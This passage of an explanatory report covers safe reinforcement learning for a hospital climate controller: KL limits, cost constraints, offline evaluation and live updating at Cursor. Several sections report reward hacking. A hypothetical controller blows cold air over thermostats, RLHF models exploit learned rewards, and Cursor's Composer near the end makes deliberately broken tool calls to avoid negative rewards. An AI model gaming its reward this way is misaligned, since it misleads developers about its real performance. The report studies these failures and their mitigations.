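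These budgets limit total divergence from the reference, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.01 at the start of this section, which limits a single update. For a Gaussian setpoint with a sigma of 0.2 °C, a total budget of 0.5 permanently keeps the mean within 0.2 °C of the reference, and 3.0 keeps it within 0.49 °C. A 2 °C shift would need a total budget of 50. If the reference is 2 °C out of date, the hospital would do better to replace it than to set a limit that loose.

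The timing of the increase is also questionable for a hospital. In the maze, the budget rose when live learning began, but that is when a hospital's critic has had the least testing. Raising the budget after the warm-up, once the critic has passed its checks, would be safer.

### When the building changes

The experiments with these five methods all kept the task the same, so they measure how fast a policy improves but give little evidence of how well it adapts when the task changes. Leaving a policy unchanged also has risks. For example, suppose an operating theatre has to cool by 3 °C before surgery. When the chiller is clean, it cools the room by 1.5 °C an hour, and the policy correctly starts two hours ahead. Once scale has cut the rate to 1 °C an hour, the same policy leaves the theatre 1 °C too warm, so it is no longer safe even though its KL divergence from the approved policy is zero.

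A fixed reference can stop the controller from correcting this kind of error. Suppose the best setpoint has moved 2 °C from the reference, each setting loses 2 points times its squared distance from the best one, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. With a reference sigma of 0.2 °C, the controller moves by

2 °C × 4 / (4 + 1/0.2²) ≈ 0.28 °C

and stops there, however long it learns and however accurate its critic. Resetting the reference to the current policy every month helps, but if sigma stays at 0.2 °C, the controller still takes five months to get halfway.

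Loosening the KL limit doesn't help until the critic has learned about the change. A week after a chiller fault, the hospital would have about 2,100 new samples among 54,000 old ones, so less than 4% of the critic's data would describe the damaged chiller. A larger KL budget then could move the policy faster in the wrong direction. Giving more weight to recent data helps with the fault, but it also makes the critic forget conditions that may return.

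A policy can adapt to some changes without being updated. If the state includes the chiller's current cooling rate, and the records cover both clean and dirty equipment, a single policy can learn to start two hours ahead when the equipment is clean and three when it is dirty. It then adapts within minutes, and the KL divergence between versions is zero because the policy itself hasn't changed. This helps most when a cleaning restores the chiller's capacity overnight, since updates would take weeks to catch up even with a KL budget of 0.04. Updates are still necessary for conditions that the sensors don't measure or the records don't cover.

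### What evidence each change of limit needs

A fall in return justifies tightening the constraints on the policy only if the policy caused the fall. Operators can test this by alternating the current policy with a frozen copy of the reference policy and comparing their returns.

| Learning policy's return | Frozen copy's return | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | A bad update | Restore the last good policy, then tighten |
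| Falls | Falls | The building has changed | Correct the critic, then consider loosening |
| Steady | Falls | The reference is out of date | Validate the learning policy as a new reference |

Reducing the budget per update after a bad update doesn't undo the error, and it slows recovery. If the error has moved the setpoint by 0.5 °C, the controller needs at least 18 updates to return with a budget of 0.01, and at least 56 with a budget of 0.001. Strengthening a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy does pull the policy back, but this is useful only if the reference is still sound.

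Comparing two policies reliably takes time. If comparable days vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, staff would need about 32 days under each policy before a 5-point difference reached twice its standard error. In those 64 days, a controller with a budget of 0.01 could move its mean by 1.8 °C. A 20-point difference would reach the same threshold after two days under each policy. Staff should therefore require less evidence to tighten the budget than to loosen it. They can act on one alarming day, check the cause, and reverse the decision if the weather explains it.

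Loosening the limit requires evidence that it is slowing the controller's adaptation. One sign is a run of updates that all use the full budget and move in the same direction, but a drifting critic would also produce this pattern. Engineers therefore need to confirm that the critic predicts recent returns correctly, including returns from small trials of the new settings. Schedules that loosen the limit after a set number of steps, as PROTO's does, skip both checks. They suit a simulator, but in a hospital, reaching the scheduled step should only prompt a review.

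Resetting the reference needs the most evidence, because it removes the protection against everything the controller has learned since the last reset. Besides performing well through a month of mild weather, the candidate has to respond properly to stored cases of heatwaves and equipment failures. Staff should judge those responses against what the equipment can do now. If the chiller has lost capacity, for example, the old policy's response to a heatwave may have to change.

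## What harms can occur inside the trust region?

A controller can stay within its KL budget at every update and still become dangerous. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change, regardless of how the actions affect people in the building. A KL limit also can't remove faults already in the reference policy or correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Separate limits on harm help, but only with harms that engineers have thought to measure.

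### Rare but dangerous actions

Suppose an update raises the probability of shutting off a ward's ventilation from one in a million decisions to one in a thousand:

KL(old, new) = 10⁻⁶ ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻³) + 0.999999 ln(0.999999/0.999) ≈ 0.001

KL(new, old) = 10⁻³ ln(10⁻³/10⁻⁶) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006

Both values are within a budget of 0.01. If the hospital's controllers together make 1,000 decisions a day, shut-offs rise from about one every three years to one a day. The budget would allow up to about ten a day if it limits KL(old, new), or about three every two days if it limits KL(new, old).

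Moving a mean setpoint by 0.055 °C, with a sigma of 0.5 °C, also gives a KL divergence of about 0.006. Nobody would notice that change, yet any KL(new, old) budget that allows it also allows the daily shut-offs.

The *chi-squared divergence* separates the two better:

χ²(new, old) = Σ new(a)² / old(a) − 1

This measure is about 1.0 for the shut-offs and 0.012 for the setpoint, because it uses the thousandfold increase itself, while KL uses only the logarithm of that increase. But it still measures rarity rather than danger, so it would penalise a harmless new action as heavily as a dangerous one.

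### When the reference policy is unsafe

A policy that exactly copies the reference policy has a KL divergence of zero, but it also repeats the reference's faults. If the old controls overheated a ward on 5% of summer afternoons, the copy will too. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) assumes that the recorded data contain both safe and unsafe runs, so its problem formulation limits expected harm as well as divergence from the recorded policy.

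Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove what closeness alone can guarantee. If the KL divergence from the recorded policy is at most δ in every state and in both directions, then

expected harm(new) ≤ expected harm(recorded) + (c + γε)√(2δ) / (1 − γ)²

Here c is the most harm possible in one step, and ε is the most that the recorded policy's actions would, on average, add to the new policy's expected harm in any state. The last term allows the new policy to be less safe than the recorded one, although Guo and colleagues read the bound as a guarantee that it is at least as safe. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that term is about 1,400 even when ε is zero, far above the maximum possible total discounted harm of 100.

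Deleting unsafe runs before pretraining might, in a hospital, remove most of the data from heatwaves. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours keeping the safe parts of unsafe runs and learning to join them.

### Giving harm its own limit

A more direct method is to record harm as a *cost*, separate from the reward, and limit its expected discounted total. The hospital could record a cost of 1 for every five minutes an occupied ward spends above 26 °C.

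Engineers could also subtract the cost from the reward, but then they have to choose how heavily to weight the cost. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

Their method, CPO, works out the weight afresh at each update. It looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return that satisfies two conditions:

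cost(old) + [1/(1 − γ)] × average cost advantage ≤ cost limit

average KL(new, old) ≤ δ

An action's cost advantage is how much more cost it leads to than the old policy's average in that state. Suppose the old policy's discounted cost is 3, the limit is 5 and γ is 0.99. The new policy's actions may then have an average cost advantage of at most 0.02. If the current policy is already over the limit and no update inside the trust region can bring it back under, CPO updates the policy solely to reduce cost.

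The first condition averages over states that the old policy visited, so the true cost can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that

cost(new) ≤ cost limit + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. This has the same form as CPO's bound on lost return, and it is just as loose.

CPO did much better than this in simulation, where it kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training. A method that adjusted the weight gradually usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. The published curves are averages over five or ten runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit by more. Achiam and colleagues also tried adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost, to give extra margin, and this generally improved compliance.

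A cost limit could prevent the ventilation shut-offs. If each shut-off is assigned a cost of 1, a rate of one in a thousand adds about 0.1 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 rules out that rate. But at the old rate, three years of records contain about one shut-off, so a cost estimate learned from them would be very unreliable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. That objection is fair for harms that nobody foresaw, but the shift is worthwhile for known harms. It is easier to require ventilation in an occupied ward than to decide how heavily a reward should penalize a ventilation shut-off relative to energy use.

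### Average limits and blocked actions

A limit on expected cost does not restrict how harm is spread over time. A policy that overheats a ward for ten hours on one day in 30 meets a limit of an average of 20 minutes a day, although patients would be far worse off than with 20 minutes every day.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a check on individual actions. At each decision, the controller uses learned value estimates to rule out actions whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold, then takes the best remaining action. The check is only as reliable as the estimates, which are weakest for actions missing from the records.

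A fixed rule needs no estimates. Software that blocks every command to shut off ventilation in an occupied ward prevents the daily shut-offs, whatever the policy has learned. However, a ward can also overheat through hundreds of decisions that each look reasonable. To prevent this, the hospital needs both a rule triggered by the ward's state, such as returning control to the old thermostat at 26 °C, and a limit on expected cost.

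### Constrained learning from a pretrained policy

A policy pretrained with a cost limit may still exceed that limit after deployment. According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), checking whether a policy meets the limit usually means estimating its cost from another policy's data, and such estimates are highly unstable.

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) pretrained policies for simulated robots with a cost limit of 20. Two of the policies exceeded that limit before any live updating, with costs of 39 and 72.

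They then studied how to continue learning. Their algorithm maximises

return − λ × (cost − limit)

and raises λ, the price of harm, while the cost is over the limit. Simply continuing from the pretrained policy and critics worked badly. On a task called BallCircle, the return fell from 166 to 55 after 100 updates, with a cost of zero. Most recorded actions had cost nothing, and pretraining had deliberately rated unrecorded actions as costly, so the policy avoided new actions even when they were safe and better.

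Their method, Marvel, corrects the critics before live updating begins. It keeps the policy frozen and retrains both critics on the records, without the pretraining penalties, to predict that policy's return and cost. It also adds a bonus for actions the policy is uncertain about.

On recorded BallCircle actions, the correction raised the rank correlation between the critic's values and actual returns from −0.39 to 0.83, and the correlation for costs from 0.17 to 0.83. The correction was much weaker for randomly chosen states and actions in another task, CarRun, where the correlations reached only −0.01 for returns and 0.13 for costs. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the corrected critics tended to be overoptimistic about unrecorded actions. They welcome this because it encourages exploration, but in a hospital this kind of error can pull a good policy towards bad actions.

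The pretrained value of λ can also be useless. On BallCircle, one offline method ended with a λ of about 1,500, but live updating needed about 0.65. Starting λ at zero instead is slow. If the cost stays at 30, which is 10 above the limit, and each update adds 0.001 times the excess, λ takes 65 updates to reach 0.65, and the policy breaks the limit in the meantime.

Marvel instead sets λ to

max(0, K_P × smoothed excess + accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

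With K_P at 0.05, a steady excess of 10 contributes 0.5 to λ within a few updates. K_P also grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it, which reduces overshooting.

The table shows average costs over five runs. CPQ and BEAR-lag are two offline methods that Chen, Wei and colleagues used for pretraining.

| Task and pretraining | Cost before live updating | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
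|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, CPQ | 11.0 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| CarRun, CPQ | 72.0 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| CarRun, BEAR-lag | 17.0 | 60.0 | 19.2 |

In the second row, Marvel brought an unsafe policy under the limit. In the third, it started with a policy that met the limit, and the cost rose to three times the limit before the policy recovered. Those 100 updates covered 300 episodes, which would be most of a year if each episode were one day at the hospital. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that costs may spike early. Marvel is therefore a way to learn quickly under a cost limit, but a hospital would still need to block certain actions and keep a trusted fallback policy during the first months.

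### Why a KL penalty slows reward hacking

The reward can also be wrong. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. For example, a hospital's temperature controller might learn to blow cold air over the thermostats while the beds stay hot. Cursor, a maker of coding software, has observed reward hacking during live updating.

Most of the theory concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model's outputs close to the kind on which the learned reward is accurate.

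The penalty counts against updates that make rare behaviour common. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives a bonus of x points for shutting off the ventilation. Raising the probability of this action from one in a million to one in a thousand gains 0.001x points per decision and incurs a penalty of 0.0059β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The gain exceeds the penalty only if x is more than about 5.9β.

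Experiments support this account. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the researchers retrained the reward model to avoid overestimates, the penalty became unnecessary. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, drops the penalty and replaces the learned reward with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct. How much a controller needs a KL penalty therefore depends on how easily its reward can go wrong.

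The size of the penalty doesn't fully determine the result, though. In theory, resetting the reference K times has the same effect as dividing β by K, so it should allow more hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with language models. The measured reward was about as high as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than in a single stage. The path training takes seems to matter as well as how far the policy moves. A hospital would still need to validate each new reference.

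### Extreme errors in the reward

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can become too small to matter. This depends on whether the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

If a policy earns a reward above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference, those rewards add at least 10 points to its average reward, however large t is. The table compares this policy's KL divergence from the reference when rewards above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference (a heavy tail) and when they have probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

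| Threshold t | Frequency under the new policy | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The gain always requires a KL of about 10 with the light tail, but with the heavy tail the required KL shrinks towards zero as the policy shifts towards rarer and more extreme rewards. If those rewards are errors, the measured reward can rise without limit while the policy is no better in practice than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

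If true usefulness has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change it only slightly. But if harm has a heavy tail, average harm can increase without limit even when the KL divergence is tiny.

They also show that the penalty works if the reward's errors have a light tail and are independent of true usefulness. In that case, weakening the penalty makes the policy steadily more useful. But they doubt that the errors are independent in practice. They mention earlier experiments in which true performance fell as optimisation went on, even though the reward models in their own tests appeared to have light tails.

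Those tests included 30,000 random sequences for each of two reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. A search for extreme cases also found little to exploit. If a policy produced the search's best sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, at a KL of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so worse cases may exist. Kwa and colleagues add that even with a heavy tail, training may never find the catastrophic policies.

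A bounded reward prevents this failure. In the hospital, a faulty energy meter could show an enormous saving, so engineers should cap the saving that counts in any one step. They should be more careful about capping the penalty for discomfort. Kwa and colleagues warn that when extreme outcomes are real, as in share trading, a capped reward gives the controller no reason to avoid the worst of them.

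Another approach is to replace KL with a different divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). In the heavy-tailed example, χ² grows from about 100,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last, while KL shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the gain in measured reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though the class excludes power laws such as 1/t³. In their language-model experiments, stronger versions of the Rényi penalty kept the measured reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL did.

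### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Even when reward errors are modest, a policy can do harm through the states it reaches. Suppose a controller supplies slightly too little cooling to a ward, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives a KL divergence of 0.005 per decision. If each decision warms the ward by 0.01 °C and nothing else removes the heat, the ward is 2.9 °C warmer after a day of about 290 decisions.

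Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured health, while the policy's reward prioritised saving money on insulin. The policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but this left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise changes in *state visitation*, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

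Their theory assumes that the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true one under the reference policy. With gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² compares the two policies' visitation of states and actions. To see why, split the measured reward into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated error. A change in visitation can raise the error's average by at most √χ² standard deviations, and the rest of the gain must be real. With r at 0.8, a measured gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

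Nobody can calculate this divergence directly for a large system, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They then subtract a penalty from the reward where the two differ. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Simulated task | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visitation | No penalty |
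|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −29.57 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −599.0 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 2.35 |

The action penalty prevented the worst hacking in every task but brought almost no improvement over the reference in the pandemic or blood glucose tasks. The visitation penalty improved on the reference in all four tasks. However, these results use whichever penalty weight scored best on the true reward for each method, and a designer normally can't see the true reward.

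A hospital could partly avoid this problem. The correlation r depends only on the reference policy, so staff could estimate it before live updating by comparing the measured reward with temperatures taken at the beds. Visitation is harder to measure because the data come from running the new policy. Without a good simulator, the penalty would detect warming in the wards only after it had begun.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty still handles heavy tails poorly when it applies to state visitation. Replacing KL with χ² is therefore as important as moving the penalty from actions to states.

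### Screening the data instead of limiting the policy

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski argue in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) that any penalty for departing from a reference policy can limit real improvements as well as reward hacking. Their method, MCVL, screens each new experience before the controller learns from it. If the reward is surprising, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both using the current reward model and critic. It accepts the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

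In one test, a simulated arm could earn a false bonus of 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. On this task and six others, MCVL's final true performance was comparable to that of a controller trained on the true reward. In the three robot tasks, a frozen pretrained policy did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL's caution did not prevent useful learning.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are always within e of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the copy's true return by at most 2e compared with rejecting it. This bound covers one experience at a time, so small losses could add up. The guarantee also depends on early data without hacking, from which the reward model and critic learn what normal progress looks like.

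A hospital's records might meet that condition if the old controls never exploited the thermostats. But the main experiments scored the copies using the simulator's true dynamics, and MCVL restarts the episode whenever it rejects an experience. Neither is possible in a real building, so the hospital would have to score the copies in a learned model and, after a rejection, hand control to the trusted policy until the ward was back in a familiar state.

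## How are updates tested before release, and what have live systems shown?

A KL limit controls how far a policy moves, but engineers still have to test whether the new policy is good enough to use. Reliable tests need a lot of data and can miss harms that nobody thought to measure. Cursor updates its coding models from live use, in one case as often as every five hours. It found that one of its models had learned to exploit its reward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in testing.

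### The release cycle

In a release cycle, engineers collect data while a fixed policy runs, then use the data to train a candidate policy. They test the candidate on stored cases or in a simulator before it controls anything. If it passes, they let it handle a small share of the work. Online services often do this with an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the results. The engineers then extend the new version to everyone or roll back to the old one.

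The policy has to stay fixed during a trial because the results apply only to the version that ran. Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a recommendation service running an approved policy on a small part of its traffic and doctors recruiting a small group of patients for a clinical trial. If every new policy needs approval, nobody can change the policy partway through the trial.

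A hospital can't assign patients' rooms to a new controller as easily as a website assigns visitors. It could try the new controller in one wing, or alternate it daily with the old one, as Luo and colleagues did in their buildings.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the improvement a trial can guarantee in advance may be close to zero, because the existing records often cannot rule out that the current policy is already the best one. They propose ignoring that possibility when choosing which data to collect, while still requiring strong evidence before replacing the policy.

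### How many trials a reliable test needs

Suppose each episode's return lies between 0 and 1, and engineers average the returns of n independent episodes under one policy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is too high by t or more:

probability ≤ exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05. If the margin t is 0.01,

n = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 15,000

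This one-sided test guards only against overestimating the policy. The table shows how long the test would take at a hospital that counts each day as one episode.

| Margin of error | Episodes needed | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 5 months |
| 0.05 | 600 | 20 months |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 41 years |

Comparing two policies takes more data. Huang and colleagues discuss a rule that switches to a new option only when the new option's lower confidence limit is above the old option's upper limit. With two options, 95% confidence and a true difference of 0.02, this rule needs about 22,000 results for each option.

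Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable returns possible, so it often requires more data than necessary. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their average is roughly normal, about 270 days are enough for a margin of 0.01. But the days also have to be independent, and ten days in one heatwave provide much less information than ten spread over a summer.

### Estimating a policy's return from another policy's data

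Engineers would prefer to know a candidate's return before it controls anything. *Importance sampling* estimates it from the old policy's records by multiplying each recorded return by a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (new probability of the action / old probability)

TRPO uses the same ratio, but applies it to one decision at a time and does not correct for the change in the states visited. Multiplying the ratios over a whole episode corrects for that change too, but makes the estimates far more variable.

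Suppose the old policy relaxes a ward's setpoint 10% of the time in every state. To test a new policy on the old policy's logs, engineers need more episodes than if they ran the new policy itself, by a factor roughly equal to the average squared importance weight.

| New probability of relaxing | One-hour episode (12 decisions) | One-day episode (288 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.01 | 1.4 |
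| 12% | 1.05 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 1.4 | 2,700 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 15 trillion |

The hospital could therefore use old records to judge a policy that relaxes 11% of the time, but not one that relaxes 20%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data needed for safe improvement by importance sampling grow exponentially with the length of the task. Small policy changes are more practical here because engineers can evaluate them with existing data.

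If the new policy takes an action that the old policy never took, no recorded episode contains it, so the estimate omits whatever would follow. With returns between 0 and 1, the omission makes the new policy look worse than it is, which is a safe error. But if engineers estimate harm in the same way, the omission makes the new policy look safer than it is.

Automatic Jump Start avoids the long product by evaluating its policy with a learned critic. This makes the estimate less variable but dependent on the critic's accuracy.

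### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns such estimates into a release rule. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return and an error rate, such as 5%. The algorithm then either proposes a new policy or reports that it found no solution. The chance that it proposes a policy with a return below the minimum is at most the chosen error rate.

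The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to search for one promising candidate policy, and the rest to calculate a lower confidence limit on that candidate's return. If it searched and tested with the same data, it would tend to pick a policy that looked good by luck. Even choosing between two policies this way could double the error rate, and a real search compares many more.

Suppose the hospital has 500 days of records and requires a return of at least 0.60. The search uses 100 days and finds a policy that relaxes the setpoint 12% of the time, with an estimated return of 0.68 on the other 400 days. The table's factor of 3.6 makes those 400 days equivalent to only about 111 direct trials of the new policy. As a rough approximation, applying Hoeffding's inequality to 111 trials gives a lower limit of 0.56, so the hospital would keep the old policy. With 400 direct trials, the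 lower limit would be about 0.62 and the new policy would pass.

The exact calculation is harder because importance weights have a heavy tail. Most are small and a few are enormous, so a single episode can dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap the largest weighted returns. This can only lower the average, so the lower limit remains valid.

In 100,000 trials on artificial data with a similar tail, the capped method never set its 95% limit too high, so it was more cautious than necessary. A bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average varies, was wrong in about 5% of trials, as intended. The bootstrap can therefore approve good policies with less data, but it has no strict guarantee.

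With few records, the search often finds a candidate that looks excellent but fails the test. To reduce this problem, one version searches only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and uses cross-validation to choose how much of the new policy to include. Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration, which uses similar mixtures, on a small grid task. It needed more episodes than their plots covered to change the policy even once.

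The guarantee weakens when engineers repeat the procedure. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point. Over k rounds, the chance of approving at least one bad policy is at most k times the error rate of one round. With nightly updates and a 5% error rate, this bound reaches 100% after 20 nights. Keeping the total at 5% over a year requires a nightly error rate of about 0.014%, which triples the number of episodes each test needs under Hoeffding's inequality.

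Like the KL bounds, the method also assumes that the building hasn't changed since the hospital collected its records.

### Keeping the old policy where evidence is thin

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), restricts changes for each action separately instead of accepting or rejecting a whole policy. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best-rated action among those with enough records.

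Suppose the old policy holds a ward's setpoint 89.9% of the time, relaxes it 10% of the time and shuts off the ventilation 0.1% of the time. In 3,000 recorded decisions, shutting off the ventilation appears about three times. If conditions in the building happened to be good those times, the critic might rate that action at 80, compared with 52 for relaxing and 50 for holding. A policy trained by ordinary learning would then shut off the ventilation every time. With N at 10, SPIBB keeps the probability of a shut-off at 0.1% and relaxes the setpoint in the other 99.9% of decisions.

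This is a large change, with a KL(new, old) of 2.3, or 230 times TRPO's usual limit. SPIBB allows it because the records contain hundreds of examples of relaxing. A KL budget would slow the change regardless of the evidence. However, SPIBB can't remove the 0.1% of shut-offs, even if the critic correctly rates them as terrible. A variant lets the policy make a rarely recorded action less likely but not more likely. It has no proven guarantee, although it was usually safer in the experiments.

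SPIBB's guarantee is also weak at practical thresholds. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where the highest possible return is 1. With N at 20 and 95% confidence, their theorem allows a loss of more than 100. To limit the loss to 0.1, the method would need about 33 million records of each action in each state before it could change how often that action is taken there.

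The experiments were much more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records on the grid and measured the average return in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst runs were sometimes far below it, even with large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. The worst runs of the SPIBB variant stayed above the old policy.

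SPIBB's advantage depended on how good the old policy was. In randomly generated environments with a very good old policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor old policy, ordinary learning was safe and better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. A hospital whose controls already keep patients comfortable is closer to the case that favours SPIBB.

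Room temperatures vary continuously, so a building almost never returns to exactly the same state, and counting exact repeats doesn't work. In tests on a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted nearby states as partial matches. Ordinary DQN, trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, did worse than the old policy on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB improved the average with N at 1 or more, and improved the worst 10% with N at 8 or more.

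Engineers would have to decide what counts as nearby in a hospital. Two afternoons at 24 °C may look alike in the sensor data but call for different actions if the ward is full on one and empty on the other. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict threshold with a gradual one and reports better safety and average returns, but the method still needs a sensible measure of how well the data cover each action.

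### Cursor Tab

Tab is a model in Cursor's code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains it on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. If 1% of them went to a new version, that version would receive 15,000 in under six minutes, although requests from the same user are not independent.

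A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

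Tab learns from on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes for the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

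This is good evidence that learning from live use can work when feedback is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. A user can ignore a bad suggestion and carry on typing. Jain's formula also treats each suggestion as a separate decision that doesn't affect what the user does next. In a hospital, mistakes can do more harm, and decisions have later effects, such as a ward gradually warming up.

An outside team tried to reproduce the approach without a large group of users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes training a small code-completion model with PPO, using another language model to score its output. The small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model about 20 times its size. Since an AI judge produced the scores in both training and testing, the result doesn't show that programmers would prefer the new model. RLinf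 limited changes to the model with a low learning rate and PPO's clip, and used no KL penalty. It recommends an A/B test before release.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

Composer is a larger Cursor model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates it from live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the new version for significant falls in performance and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

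The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues explain that older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They describe no KL limit, so the main safeguards they report are fresh data, large batches and the regression tests. They also don't say whether each version goes to a small share of users first.

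In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures, which are its own, without sample sizes or margins of error. Chance is probably not the main concern because Cursor has so much traffic. If 80% of edits had stayed before and the increase is relative, about 3,700 edits per version would be enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A bigger uncertainty is what the measures miss, such as a security flaw in an edit that users keep for months because they haven't noticed the flaw.

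Composer also learned to exploit how Cursor calculated its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and the model has a 30% chance of success, a valid attempt averages −0.4 points, while a broken call scores zero. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

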